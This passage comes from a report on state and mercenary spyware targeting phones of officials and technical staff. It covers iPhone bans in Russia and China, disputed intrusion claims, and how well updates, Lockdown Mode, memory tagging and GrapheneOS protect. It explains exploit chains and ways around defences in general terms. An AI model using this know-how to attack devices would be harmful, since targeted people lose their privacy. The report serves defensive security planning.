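In practice, Kremlin staff could still own iPhones, although one official told Kommersant that they had to throw them away or give them to their children. On 1 June the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the administration prohibited iPhones for official purposes but that staff were free to use them privately. He said that as many as 30 per cent still did, according to CyberScoop.

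The bans spread that summer:

- **Rostec**, the state-owned industrial and defence group, prohibited Apple devices for work at all its companies, as TASS's *Rostec employees banned from using Apple devices for business* (2023) reported on 13 July.
- **The industry and trade ministry** banned iPhones for work from 17 July, including for work email.
- **The digital development ministry** stopped staff from opening work email and documents on Apple devices. Interfax's *Russian Digital Development Ministry prohibits employees from using iPhone, iPad devices* (2023) quotes the minister in August as saying that private use was still allowed.

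The Financial Times reported in July that the finance and energy ministries had similar bans or were about to introduce them (Today in the Markets reposted the article as *Thousands of Russian officials to give up iPhones over US spying fears*). These bans covered only work use. According to The Moscow Times, the exiled journalist Farida Rustamova reported a stricter rule for cabinet meetings, where officials could not use their iPhones at all.

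### How far officials complied

Ministries can detect officials using iPhones for work email more easily than they can detect them discussing work on a private phone. A person close to one ministry told the Financial Times that its IT staff could see when someone opened work email on an iPhone. Alexey Lukatsky, a Russian security specialist, said most officials had ignored earlier limits on reading work email on uncertified devices. The intelligence expert Andrey Soldatov said the presidential administration had long resisted restrictions simply because officials liked their iPhones.

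In October 2024 the newspaper Vedomosti found that Russian state bodies had spent four times as much on iPhones in the first nine months of that year as in the same months of 2023, according to Reuters' *Russian government iPhone purchases rise despite security concerns, Vedomosti reports* (2024). Artemchuk (2024), in *Russian officials increase public procurement of iPhones fourfold despite their ban*, gives the total as only about $71,400, up from $17,000. At $1,000 each, that would buy about seventy phones for the entire Russian state. The leading buyers, according to www1.ru's *Нам не страшен шпионаж* (2024), included a St Petersburg heating utility, a regional television company, a technology park and the State Kremlin Palace, which is a concert hall. None of them is a ministry known to have banned iPhones, so the purchases are weak evidence of whether officials there obeyed.

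Many agencies still had iPhone bans in March 2026, according to *Депутатов принудительно отлучают от iPhone* (2026), from the Russian technology news site CNews. But federal officials in the Siberian region of Buryatia were only advised not to use iPhones at work, Gazeta N1's *Айфоны попали под блокировку* reported. Members of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, had no special guidance and chose their own phones, a senior member told Gazeta.Ru in *«Американский шпион в кармане»* (2026). Some still had iPhones, and the subject came up only because Apple had begun blocking the accounts of members under US sanctions.

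### From one brand to any phone

In June 2026 the FSB said that foreign intelligence services had planted malware on the phones of senior Russian officials. Its statement named no country and gave no technical evidence (Paganini, 2026, *Russia’s FSB Says Foreign Spies Infected Officials’ Phones With Malware*). The FSB did not connect the case to Triangulation, according to The Record's *Russia claims foreign spy agencies hacked officials' phones*.

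The accompanying advice was stricter than the bans of 2023. The FSB told officials not to discuss confidential matters on or near mobile phones, and Meduza's *FSB says foreign intelligence agencies planted ‘spyware’ on Russian officials’ phones* (2026) quotes the warning without exempting any brand. Officials had a recent reason to take it seriously, because in autumn 2025 Bloomberg had published transcripts of calls involving Yuri Ushakov, a presidential aide. Nobody has established how the transcripts leaked. The journalist Andrei Zakharov suggested that someone had either infected Ushakov's phone or intercepted an ordinary mobile call, which using a different phone would not have prevented.

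Galeotti also sees a possible political motive. Russia's elite was growing discontented, and warning its members that the NSA might be listening would also remind them that the FSB might be.

Russia's dispute with Apple has become as much about control as about espionage. Apple refused to install the Russian app store RuStore and the state messenger Max on its devices, and the antimonopoly service opened a case in August 2026, according to UNN's *They constantly play dirty tricks and do nasty things* (2026). That September a Duma committee's deputy chairman urged Russians to stop buying Apple products because, he said, the company could disable them remotely. In November *Russia tightens control over foreign technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the authorities had put Apple on a surveillance register. They want it to keep data for three years and give Russian security agencies users'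 phone and message records on request, a version of the cooperation Russia accused Apple of offering the United States. They could ban Apple's services if it refuses.

Ordinary Russians can still own iPhones. The digital development ministry said in 2026 that no state body had the legal power to cut off one manufacturer's phones, according to Life.ru's *Слухи об отключении iPhone развеяны*.

### China's limits and NATO's approval

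China restricted iPhones in government offices a few months after Russia did. Bloomberg's *China’s ban on iPhones at some government agencies over security fears* (2023) reported in September that staff at some central government regulators had been told in chat groups and meetings not to use iPhones or other foreign-branded phones at work. The Verge Today's *China bans iPhone use for government work*, an unofficial copy of a report in The Verge, says that officials also could not bring such phones into the office. If so, the Chinese rule addresses the risk that a phone never used for work could still record a meeting, which most of the Russian bans do not.

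China also has large phone makers, so its officials can replace a foreign phone with a domestic one. Russia has no mass-produced phone of its own. CNews found only 90 apps in the official store for Aurora, a Russian operating system, ten years after its launch. Most phones in Russia run Android, which comes from Google, another American company.

By contrast, after tests by the German government, NATO approved iPhones and iPads in February 2026 for information classified up to NATO Restricted, without special software or settings, according to Apple's *iPhone and iPad approved to handle classified NATO information* (2026). Restricted is NATO's lowest level of classification, so the approval does not cover the alliance's most important secrets. The two policies are compatible because Russia fears that Apple will help the United States, and most NATO governments have much less reason to fear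 this.

### What a ban achieves

A ban on iPhones stops attacks that work only on iPhones. The Triangulation chain depended on Apple's fonts, kernel and chips, so it would not have worked on an Android phone. An attacker who had spent years on it would have had to buy or develop another attack, which is a real obstacle, especially if officials switch to several kinds of phone. A ban also protects against secret help from Apple, if Apple gives any.

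Banning iPhones does not stop attackers who can afford an exploit chain for Android, since brokers and spyware companies sell those too. The replacement phone may also be less secure than the iPhone. The digital development ministry told staff to use Android phones or computers for work email but refused to buy Android phones for those who didn't have one, so some may have used cheap or old models.

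The bans on work use also don't protect conversations held near an official's private phone, whatever its make. A person close to one ministry told the Financial Times that everyone was complaining about having to carry a second phone or tablet. Work email is now on the second device, so an attacker who infects the private iPhone can no longer read it. But if the official takes both devices into a meeting, the attacker can still listen through the iPhone's microphone. The FSB's advice to keep confidential conversations away from all phones protects them much better than a ban on one make.

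An American AI lab would gain even less from banning iPhones than a Russian ministry would. Russia worries that Apple might help a hostile government, but the lab mainly worries about foreign spies exploiting security flaws in Apple's software, and those spies can find flaws in Android too.

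## Other phone attacks on staff of technical organisations

Two other reported phone attacks involve staff of technical organisations, and the evidence for both is weaker than for the attack on Kaspersky. Chinese authorities allege that the NSA used an employee's phone to get into the computers of China's National Time Service Center. iVerify suspects that somebody attacked the iPhones of six people, at least one of them connected with an AI company, but Apple rejects the claim.

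### From an administrator's phone to the time centre's computers

The National Time Service Center in Xi'an generates and broadcasts China's standard time, which the country's phone networks, banks, power grid and armed forces rely on. On 19 October 2025, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre. In a technical report on the case, China's national computer emergency centre said the attackers got in through Triangulation (CNCERT, 2025).

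According to CNCERT, the attackers used a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign brand of phone to spy on more than ten staff from 24 March 2022. They took contacts, text messages, photo albums and locations. In September 2022 they obtained the login for an office computer through a network administrator's phone, and used the login to control the computer remotely. Between 11 April and 3 August 2023, they logged in to this computer more than 80 times through an anonymising network and explored the centre's internal network from there.

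On 3 August they planted their first tool, on a computer used to manage the network. The tool was crude, and they had to switch off the antivirus software remotely each time before they started it. In spring 2024 they replaced it with a set of three programs that kept control of the computer, carried hidden traffic and stole data. That May and June they attacked the firewall and the server that checks logins for internet access. CNCERT counts 42 tools. CGTN's *China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025), an English account from Chinese state media, adds that the NSA tried to plant code that could disable the centre's ground-based timing system, but does not claim that the attempt succeeded.

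If this account is true, an attacker used a hacked phone to get into an organisation's computers, which ANSSI had not yet seen, and a stolen login can remain useful after the spyware has gone. In CNCERT's chronology, the attacks on the phones ended on 11 April 2023, the day the series of 80 logins began. Kaspersky exposed Triangulation on 1 June, and the logins continued for another two months. Resetting an infected phone after reading Kaspersky's report would not have shut the attackers out of the office computer unless the login was also changed.

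CNCERT does not say what kind of login the attackers took, where on the phone it was, or whether the office computer required any further proof of identity. Triangulation's implant could copy saved passwords, text messages and writing in photographs, so the login could have come from any of these. CNCERT also does not explain why the attackers, who had remote control by September 2022, did not begin their regular logins until April.

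### What China published, and what it left out

Most of CNCERT's evidence is about the computers. The captions in its report refer to records of the antivirus software being switched off, stolen data captured in June 2024, the tools' modules and the addresses of the attackers' servers. The text discusses the phones in only a few sentences and doesn't include a malicious message, a sending account, a trace from an infected phone or a version of iOS. The listed servers date from August 2023 to May 2024, after the attacks on the phones had ended.

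Kaspersky had published the names of Triangulation's servers and the traces it leaves on a phone. CNCERT could have made its claim much easier to check by reporting that one of the centre's phones had contacted one of those servers. CNCERT did not name the make of phone, although Triangulation's exploits work only on Apple devices. The ministry did not name the make either, and claimed to have evidence but included none in its post on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, according to Fortune's *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using 'special cyberattack weapons'* (2025).

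The dates are at least possible. By April 2023 Apple had blocked the route Triangulation used to infect newer iPhones but not older ones, so any phones the attackers were still infecting then must have been older models or missing updates. But all of this was public by 2025, so someone inventing the account could easily have made the dates fit. The Chinese accounts also differ slightly, though the differences could easily be slips. CGTN dates the start of the phone attacks to 25 March 2022, a day later than CNCERT does, and the use of the stolen logins to 18 April 2023, a week later than CNCERT does.

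CNCERT gives three reasons for blaming the NSA, and all of them concern the tools on the computers:

- **Similar code.** The main data-stealing tool loads its modules in the same way as DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking framework, and much of the code is closely related.
- **The same hiding place.** Another tool starts itself by changing the same part of the Windows settings as the tools of the Equation Group, a name researchers use for hackers they link to the NSA.
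- **Better encryption.** The tools wrap their traffic in more layers than NOPEN, an older NSA tool.

The similar code is the best of these pieces of evidence, but it counts for less than it once did, because a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked many of the NSA's tools years ago and other attackers could study them. Many attackers use the same hiding place. The encryption differs from the older tool's, and calling it an "upgrade" assumes that the NSA made both tools.

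When The Record published *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*, neither China's allies nor any private security company had backed the accusation, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny it. According to The Record, Western commentators see such claims as attempts to deflect criticism of China's own hacking. Two months earlier, agencies from more than a dozen allied countries had jointly blamed three Chinese technology companies for spying on critical infrastructure. However, the time centre serves China's armed forces and is the kind of target a foreign intelligence agency would want.

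The Chinese security company Antiy had also listed Russia and China among Triangulation's known targets, in a table in *Airborne Delivery and Covert Penetration*. This is the write-up of a talk given a month before the ministry's accusation. The table is weak support because it does not name any victims and Antiy's editors added material after the talk. Antiy's work on the implant is more useful. Its researchers ran a copy of the implant against their own server and reproduced its status messages, list of installed apps and sound recording. This independently confirms part of Kaspersky's analysis, but does not show whose phones the attackers infected.

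Antiy also describes an iPhone implant that it captured in 2014, which contains an identifying code found in one of the leaked NSA tools. If Antiy is right, the NSA was attacking iPhones long before 2022, which makes the Chinese accusation more plausible. Antiy could not tell whether the 2014 implant was an early version of Triangulation.

Somebody probably broke into the centre's computers, though only Chinese authorities have examined them. The claim that the attackers came in through a phone is plausible but unproven. It is still a useful warning, because the attack it describes requires only capabilities that Triangulation had. In that account, the attackers needed the phone of just one administrator, who was not senior. An employer could also have noticed the eighty logins through an anonymising network, several of them in the early hours, without examining any phones.

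### NICKNAME and the crashing iPhones

In June 2025 iVerify reported that somebody might have attacked iPhones through an iMessage flaw that iVerify called NICKNAME. iPhone users can share a name, photo and wallpaper with their contacts, and when a user changes any of these, iMessage sends an update to the contacts' phones. These updates don't necessarily produce a visible notification.

iVerify's *What’s in a (Nick)name*, the technical report, traces the flaw to imagent, the background process that handles iMessage traffic. This process keeps lists of the updates. When a list changed, one part of the process packed it up to send to other parts of the system, while another part could still be altering it. If several updates arrived in quick succession, the first part could try to read an item whose memory the phone had already released for other uses. This normally causes a crash. An attacker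 who can control what now occupies that memory may be able to go further and run code. From iOS 18.3, the first part works from a fixed copy of the list, so the two can no longer interfere with each other.

iVerify's customers let its software collect crash logs from their phones. The company examined logs from nearly 50,000 devices between April 2024 and January 2025. Crashes involving these updates made up 0.0016 per cent of all the crash-related files, or about one in 60,000. (Elsewhere, iVerify puts the share below 0.001 per cent, which contradicts its own table.) The crashes appeared only on phones belonging to people affiliated with governments, political campaigns, media organisations and technology companies, whom iVerify considers much likelier targets than most of its users.

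The rarity of the crashes is weaker evidence than it seems, because imagent seldom crashes for any reason. All imagent crashes together made up only 0.0042 per cent of the files, so the updates were involved in more than a third of them. An ordinary bug would also produce this pattern.

The choice of victims is better evidence, but its strength depends on what share of iVerify's users are likely targets, which iVerify does not give. In a blog post, iVerify (2025) counts four phones with clear signs of NICKNAME. If crashes struck phones at random and one user in ten were a likely target, the chance that all four phones belonged to likely targets would be one in 10,000. If half the users were likely targets, it would be one in 16. iVerify says the overwhelming majority of its users are ordinary people, which would put the chance closer to the smaller figure. But politicians and journalists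 may message far more people than most users do, and so run into a harmless bug more often.

One phone provided further evidence. About 20 seconds after a crash, something began changing folders that hold message attachments, and it changed 16 of them within another 20 seconds. All 16 were later found to be empty. Triangulation's attackers also left empty attachment folders behind, but such a folder alone is only a weak sign of an attack. iVerify acknowledges that the owner might have deleted a lot of messages at once. It still finds it hard to rule out that an implant was deleting its traces, because it says the same thing happened twice, each time 20 seconds after a crash and well outside business hours. However, the timeline in its report shows no crash just before the second occasion, about 80 days later.

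A senior EU official's phone also had one of the crashes. About a month later, Apple sent the official a threat notification, which warns users that someone appears to have targeted them with mercenary spyware. The notification might be unrelated to the crash, because Apple does not explain what prompts these warnings and a senior official may well face several separate attacks.

iVerify did not find any spyware, as Orr (2025), in *iMessage flaw may have allowed for zero-click targeted attacks*, points out. It also has no working exploit. In its tests, it could send an update only after the sender and recipient had already been in contact, and it does not know how an attacker would get round that. To take over a phone, an attacker would probably also need another flaw to learn how the phone's memory was laid out. iVerify even allows that the crashes could be an accidental side effect of an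 attack through a different flaw.

The technical report is more cautious than the publicity around it. In the report, iVerify has "moderate confidence" that somebody compromised at least one phone, whereas the blog post describes "clear signs of successful exploitation" on two. The report also leaves open whether Lockdown Mode has any effect on NICKNAME, but iVerify's chief operating officer, Rocky Cole, told Axios that the mode could probably have prevented the infections.

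### Apple's reply

Apple confirmed that the bug existed but denied that anyone had used it to attack its customers. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, wrote in a statement that data from iPhones in use pointed to a "conventional software bug" (quoted in Axios, *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S*, 2025). He added that iVerify had not supplied meaningful technical evidence for its claims and that Apple knew of no credible sign of an attack.

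Apple can judge better than iVerify how common the crash was, because it has crash data from many more phones. If many ordinary people had the same crash, iVerify's best argument would fail. But Apple did not publish its data or even say that ordinary users were affected, and it has a commercial interest in denying that spies got into its phones. iVerify has the opposite interest, since it sells software that looks for such attacks. NowSecure (2025), another mobile security company with the same interest as iVerify, found iVerify's analysis credible and saw similarities to earlier attacks such as FORCEDENTRY.

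iVerify also thinks that the attacker might be China. The evidence for this is only circumstantial. According to iVerify, each victim had either been a target of the Chinese Communist Party before, or had business that ran counter to its interests or particularly interested it, or had campaigned against it. SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* turns this into a claim that Chinese state hackers had previously targeted all of them. iVerify's three categories are much broader, and would cover many people in technology and politics whom China has never attacked. China denies accusations of cyberespionage, as Klepper (2025), in *‘The world is in a mobile security crisis’*, notes.

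The connection to AI is also weak. The blog post mentions people affiliated with "A.I. companies", the technical report refers only to technology companies, and Axios mentions a single AI company. None of them identifies the company or the person's job, so the victim could be an executive, an engineer or an outside adviser. NICKNAME is therefore only a disputed sign that somebody may have attacked a person connected with an AI company.

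### How the cases compare

| | Kaspersky | National Time Service Center | NICKNAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Targets** | Several dozen managers and researchers | More than ten staff, including a network administrator | Six people in government, politics, media and technology |
| **Way in** | Unseen iMessage attachment | Messaging flaw that CNCERT links to Triangulation | Suspected: rapid iMessage profile updates |
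| **Evidence from the phones** | Exploits, implant, traces and network traffic | None in the text of CNCERT's report | Crash logs, and emptied folders on one phone |
| **Employer's systems** | No effect on business or customer data, according to Kaspersky | Intruders reached office computers and a login server, according to CNCERT | No evidence of entry |
| **Outside support** | Apple fixed all four flaws and credited Kaspersky; Antiy reproduced parts of the implant's behaviour | None; the NSA neither confirms nor denies | Apple confirms the bug but disputes the attack; NowSecure finds the analysis credible |
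| **Status** | Confirmed | Alleged by one government | Suspected and disputed |

The two best-supported claims in this table are that a state-grade attacker infected the phones of technical staff at Kaspersky, and that iMessage had another flaw that could crash a phone's messaging process. There is almost no public evidence for the claim that matters most to a lab, that attackers reached an employer's network through a phone. Kaspersky had in-house experts, a monitored network and colleagues who let the attackers infect their phones again. Few other victims have any of these, so it isn't surprising that the other cases are harder to settle.

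### No public case at a frontier lab

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public report that an employee of a named frontier AI lab has received a threat notification or had spyware on their phone. This is weak evidence that such attacks have not happened, because they would probably not be reported publicly.

Most recipients of threat notifications never go public. Apple sent warnings to users in 110 countries in the summer of 2026, and John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, described the public cases as the tip of a "huge notification iceberg", according to Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026). Apple sent another round to users in 99 countries that autumn. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least two people shared their notifications, and identifies a reporter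 based in Turkey and a Lebanese documentary filmmaker among the targets. The reporter called his notification a "badge of honour" and took it as an endorsement of his work.

An engineer at an AI lab has more reason to stay quiet, because a public post could worry colleagues and investors, break a confidentiality agreement and alert the attackers that someone had noticed them. The engineer might not even tell the lab, since Apple sends the warning to the user's own email addresses and Apple Account. The known victims are therefore mostly people whose work gives them a reason to speak out, and the lack of engineers among them is weak evidence of whom spies are targeting.

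Recipients also can't tell from a notification whether an attack succeeded. Costin Raiu, a researcher who checked several of the autumn notifications, had found no signs of compromise in the logs at that point. An engineer who received a warning might therefore have nothing definite to report, even after having the phone examined.

There would be no public reports if no state had ever attacked a lab employee's phone, so the lack of reports isn't evidence of hidden attacks. The case for expecting such attacks has to rest on what states can do and what labs have that they want. A lab could improve the public record by publishing how many of its staff had received warnings, without naming them or describing the attacks. Kaspersky published much more than that, but analysing attacks is its business, and a lab has less to gain from publishing its security team's findings.

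## How much protection a hardened phone gives

Updates, restarts, Lockdown Mode and newer chips each make part of an exploit chain harder to carry out, but no commercially available measure blocks the whole chain. A phone with all of them should withstand the leaked kits that criminals now use. We know much less about how the phone would fare against a state that had prepared a chain for it, because the public evidence comes from attacks that somebody caught.

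### Updates and restarts

Updates can break an exploit chain at any step that relies on a known flaw, but not at a step that relies on a zero-day. Two commercial spyware infections show the difference.

In January and early February 2025, a Paragon customer used a zero-click exploit to install the company's Graphite spyware on a European journalist's iPhone. *Paragon ‘Graphite’ Spyware Linked to Zero-Click Hacks on Newest iPhones* (SecurityWeek, 2025) reports that Citizen Lab found the infection in the phone's logs, and found another on a second journalist's phone that had contacted the same server. The first phone was running iOS 18.2.1, and Apple didn't fix the flaw until iOS 18.3.1, released that February, so no update available at the time would have protected either journalist.

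The other victim, a member of Serbia's student protest movement, had their phone examined after a warning from Apple. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) dates the infection to December 2025 and January 2026. Citizen Lab believes the attackers used an iMessage exploit that stopped working with iOS 18.4.1, which Apple released in April 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The phone was therefore probably about eight months behind on updates, though Citizen Lab does not give its iOS version, and Apple's fix may have been less complete than Citizen Lab thinks. If the phone was out of date, a customer of one of the best-known spyware companies infected it with an old exploit that a routine update would have blocked.

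States with their own hackers also use old flaws. The security company Sekoia described a campaign in autumn 2026 that it attributes, with moderate to high confidence, to APT29, a group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers planted code on websites in the United States, Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria, and infected visitors' phones without the visitors tapping anything. Every flaw already had a fix, according to Sekoia. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026), a community news summary, compared this claim with Apple's notices and found that one of the fixes was missing from those it checked for iOS 16.7, a version for older iPhones.

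Owners of old phones also have to wait longer for some fixes. On 28 September 2026 Apple fixed a flaw in its graphics software that attackers may already have used against selected people. Phones from 2018, which can't run the newer versions of iOS, got the fix four weeks later, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026). An employer can avoid this delay by replacing phones before they lose support for new versions of iOS.

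A restart, which CERT-FR recommends doing regularly, can remove the implant, the last step of the attack, but it doesn't fix any of the flaws that the attack uses. If a phone had been restarted daily, the Triangulation attackers would have had to send about 30 messages to keep it infected for the 30 days that their implant could otherwise run. Each message would have given network monitoring another chance to catch them. This would be little extra work for the attackers, since software can send the messages. A restart also doesn't protect passwords that they have already copied.

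Restarts may not keep working even this well. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro that survived a restart, iTnews reported. Spyware built on the same flaws could presumably have survived one too.

### What Lockdown Mode switches off

Lockdown Mode acts mainly on the first step, the way in. It makes the phone refuse many kinds of data that a stranger could otherwise send it:

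- **Messages.** The phone blocks most attachments apart from certain image formats, and shows no link previews.
- **Web pages.** The browser turns off some complex features, such as the system that speeds up JavaScript by translating it into machine code as it runs.
- **Calls and invitations.** The phone blocks FaceTime calls from people the owner has not called in the past 30 days, and invitations to Apple services. Pegasus has used Apple's home automation and device-finding features in its exploit chains, according to CERT-FR.
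- **Radio.** The phone stops using 2G and 3G networks and does not join insecure Wi-Fi automatically.

The radio restrictions matter because a phone on 2G cannot check that a mast is genuine, so someone nearby with a fake mast can make the phone connect to it. CERT-FR describes a product from Intellexa that worked with such equipment and attacked the baseband processor, the chip that handles mobile signals, without any action by the owner.

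Lockdown Mode offers much less protection once an attacker is running code on the phone, because the kernel and hardware still have the same flaws. It also leaves some ways in open. The phone still decodes permitted image formats, and the attachment restrictions apply to Apple's Messages app, while other messaging apps process attachments themselves. In 2024, Graphite's operators added people to WhatsApp groups and sent a PDF that the targets' phones processed automatically. Most of the known victims used Android, but CERT-FR notes that Apple warned at least one iPhone user. Removing unneeded messaging apps therefore adds useful protection.

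### Has anyone broken into a phone in Lockdown Mode?

Apple told TechCrunch in March 2026 that it was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device in Lockdown Mode. The title of MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) overstates this, because Apple's statement covers only mercenary spyware attacks that Apple knew about. It would not cover an attack by a state that used its own exploits, as the Triangulation attackers may have done, even if Apple had detected the attack.

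Apple has a commercial interest in saying that Lockdown Mode works, but independent researchers support its claim. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who runs Amnesty International's security lab, said that he and his colleagues had seen no evidence of mercenary spyware infecting an iPhone while the mode was on, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026). His lab examines the phones of people governments spy on, so it is well placed to notice if the mode fails.

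The lack of known successful attacks on phones in Lockdown Mode is hard to interpret without knowing how many attackers tried. Suppose that 100 attacks had all failed, and that researchers would have noticed any success. The true success rate could still be about 3 per cent, because at that rate there is roughly a one in twenty chance of 100 failures in a row. Nobody has published the number of attempts, and researchers certainly do not notice every success, since even Kaspersky's staff carried infected phones for years without noticing.

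Observed cases of Lockdown Mode stopping an attack are better evidence. MacRumors reports that Citizen Lab has seen it block both Pegasus and Predator, and that Google found spyware that aborts the attack when it detects the mode, as Coruna does. The developers may have had no exploit that worked in Lockdown Mode, or they may have feared that a failed attempt on such a cautious person's phone would expose them, but in either case the owner escaped that attack.

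On 3 November 2026, Calif posted a video of an iPhone 18 Pro that it said it had jailbroken with Lockdown Mode on. The attack began with a malicious PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files between nearby devices. The user accepted the file, so this was not a zero-click attack, as BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* points out. At the time of the attack, the phone had downloaded iOS 27.2 but not installed it. The user then installed the update, and the jailbreak remained. The video therefore doesn't show whether the attack would work on a phone already running iOS 27.2, which fixed most of the flaws that Calif's earlier jailbreaks used. It does suggest that updating a compromised phone may not clean it.

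Calif published no technical details with the video, and MacTrast warned that such a video would be easy to fake. Later reports make a fake less likely. Two accounts of a mid-November Forbes article describe how Calif and OpenAI found about 35 flaws in Apple products with GPT-6 Cyber, an AI model for security work, and built an exploit against Lockdown Mode. According to Mediasat's *OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find about 35 flaws in Apple devices* (2026), the exploit "strips that protection away", but according to Infobae's *Investigadores descubren 35 vulnerabilidades en iPhone y Mac utilizando GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), it bypasses only certain protections. Infobae's version fits better with the advice of Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, who still recommends Lockdown Mode because it protects against many other kinds of attack. Calif says Apple has already fixed many of the flaws.

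Lockdown Mode has a good record against commercial spyware. Skilled researchers appear to have bypassed at least some of its protections in a demonstration, but there is no public case of a spy doing so. A lab employee who turns it on loses very little, mainly some attachments, some web pages and calls from new contacts.

### Memory tagging

Most exploits described so far work by making a program read or write memory it should not touch. Memory tagging lets the processor catch many of these accesses as they happen. The chip designer ARM developed the version that phones use, and Apple built its own system, Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), around it. iPhones have had MIE since the A19 chip of 2025. MIE depends on the chip, so an update cannot add it to an older phone.

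The hardware divides memory into 16-byte blocks and gives each block a tag, a number from 0 to 15. When the system allocates memory to a program, it tags the blocks and puts the same tag in the pointer, the address the program uses to reach them. The processor compares the two tags each time the program uses the pointer.

Suppose a picture decoder is given 32 bytes of memory, in two blocks tagged 5. The next two blocks hold another part of the program's data and are tagged 9. A malicious picture makes the decoder write 40 bytes. The first 32 go through, but the 33rd would land in a block tagged 9. The decoder's pointer is tagged 5, so the processor stops the program. The attacker crashes the program without gaining control of it, and the phone may keep a crash log that an investigator can read.

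Tags also catch a program that tries to use memory it has already released. When the program releases the two blocks, the system changes their tag from 5 to, say, 12, so an old pointer with the tag 5 no longer works. The iMessage flaw that iVerify called NICKNAME was a mistake of this type.

With only 16 possible tags, an attacker who guesses at random will be right about once in 16 tries. A chain that needs two correct guesses in a row would work about once in 256 tries, and nearly every failure would cause a crash. Apple also tries to stop attackers from learning the tags, so that they have to guess.

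Tagging cannot detect some mistakes. Fields in the same record share a tag, so the processor does not detect an error when a write to one field runs over into the field beside it. Tagging also does not help when a program runs exactly as written but its code is faulty, for instance because it grants a permission without checking who asked.

Apple's research found that MIE disrupts every publicly known exploit chain against modern iOS, according to Calif. This is a strong result, but testing against known chains doesn't show how attackers will adapt. In May 2026, Calif showed that attackers could adapt, with what it called the first public exploit of a macOS kernel memory error to survive MIE on Apple's M5 chip. The exploit combined two flaws and altered only the kernel's data, without making it run different code. It began with an ordinary user's access to a Mac, which is an easier start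 than a spy would have. Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit, according to the extract from Calif's post in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*.

The October jailbreak of the iPhone 18 Pro then got past MIE on a phone. A week later, Calif jailbroke Apple's new iPhone Duo through Signal and iMessage on the day it went on sale. Cybernews' *Apple’s Lockdown Mode faces fresh scrutiny after iPhone jailbreak video* says Calif shared the details only with Apple. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much luck, time or prior access these attacks needed.

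MIE makes exploits harder to build, but AI models are speeding up the work. iTnews reports that Calif built the Mac exploit in under a week. Duong expects more flaws to emerge for the next six months to a year, until models can also write the fixes without human help. If he is right, prices and timescales from a few years ago are a poor guide to who can afford to attack a hardened phone.

### Android's Advanced Protection Mode and GrapheneOS

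CERT-FR recommends Advanced Protection Mode, which Google introduced with Android 16, as the Android counterpart to Lockdown Mode. It blocks apps from outside approved stores, refuses 2G connections, restricts what can connect by cable to a locked phone, and turns off some of the browser's riskier methods of speeding up JavaScript. It also uses memory tagging on phones with suitable chips. Most of these settings defend against the initial break-in, while memory tagging can also interrupt later steps of an attack. The mode restarts a phone that has stayed locked for three days, which does little for a phone in daily use.

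GrapheneOS, a free version of Android that an independent project maintains mainly for Google's Pixel phones, goes further. Its developers replaced the part of the system that allocates memory with one that makes memory errors harder to exploit, and they use memory tagging widely on the Pixels that support it. Owners can install Google's services as ordinary sandboxed apps, without the special privileges those services have on other Android phones. By default, the phone restarts if it hasn't been unlocked for 18 hours.

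These changes make both entry and the later steps harder, but GrapheneOS still uses Android's Linux kernel, which contains a lot of code, and the phone maker still supplies the software for the baseband processor. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped find more than 2,000 bugs in Linux and write working exploits for 948 of them, according to Mediasat. Many of those bugs may be in parts of Linux that phones do not use.

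The case for GrapheneOS rests more on its design than on a public record of attacks it has stopped. It has few users, which makes it a less attractive target for a spyware company that wants to sell one exploit to many customers. The small number of users would not give a state that wanted a particular lab's secrets the same reason to ignore it, especially if the lab gave everyone the same phone.

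### What device management can and cannot do

Device management sets rules for a phone, such as requiring a passcode or forbidding certain apps, through controls that Apple or Google built into the system. The image decoder, the browser and the kernel are the same programs as on an unmanaged phone with the same software version and settings, so a malicious picture that takes over one phone will also take over the other.

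Management software also relies on the phone's operating system to report which version is running and whether the phone follows the employer's rules. An implant that controls the kernel could falsify that report. A compliant status on the employer's dashboard is therefore good evidence of the phone's version and settings only if the phone has not been compromised.

Central management protects phones indirectly. An employer with 1,000 phones can make sure that none falls eight months behind on updates, as the Serbian activist's phone apparently did. It can also refuse old models and remove unused messaging apps. However, the management server becomes a valuable target, because anyone who controls it can change the settings on every phone.

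Companies that want both device management and Lockdown Mode have to enrol the phone before turning the mode on. While it is on, the owner can't install new configuration profiles or enrol the phone in a new management system, according to Centrum.cz's *Režim blokování (Lockdown Mode) v iPhonu ochrání před cíleným spywarem* (2026).

### What would have interrupted Triangulation

Nobody has rerun the attack against each measure, so most of the answers are inferences from how the chain worked.

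| Measure | Likely effect on the attack | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt updates | None until January 2023, when iOS 16.3 closed the way in on newer iPhones | Documented by Apple's fixes |
| Daily restarts | Removed the implant, so the attackers had to infect the phone again each day | Removal documented; daily effort inferred |
| Lockdown Mode | Probably stopped the attack at the first message, because the attachment was not an ordinary picture | Inferred |
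| Memory tagging | Could have crashed the font or WebKit exploit; less likely to stop the hardware bypass | Inferred; no iPhone had it then |
| Device management | No effect on the exploits; could have flagged phones that kept failing to update | Inferred |
| An Android phone, with or without GrapheneOS | The chain would not have run, because it relied on Apple's software and chips | Follows from the design of the exploits |

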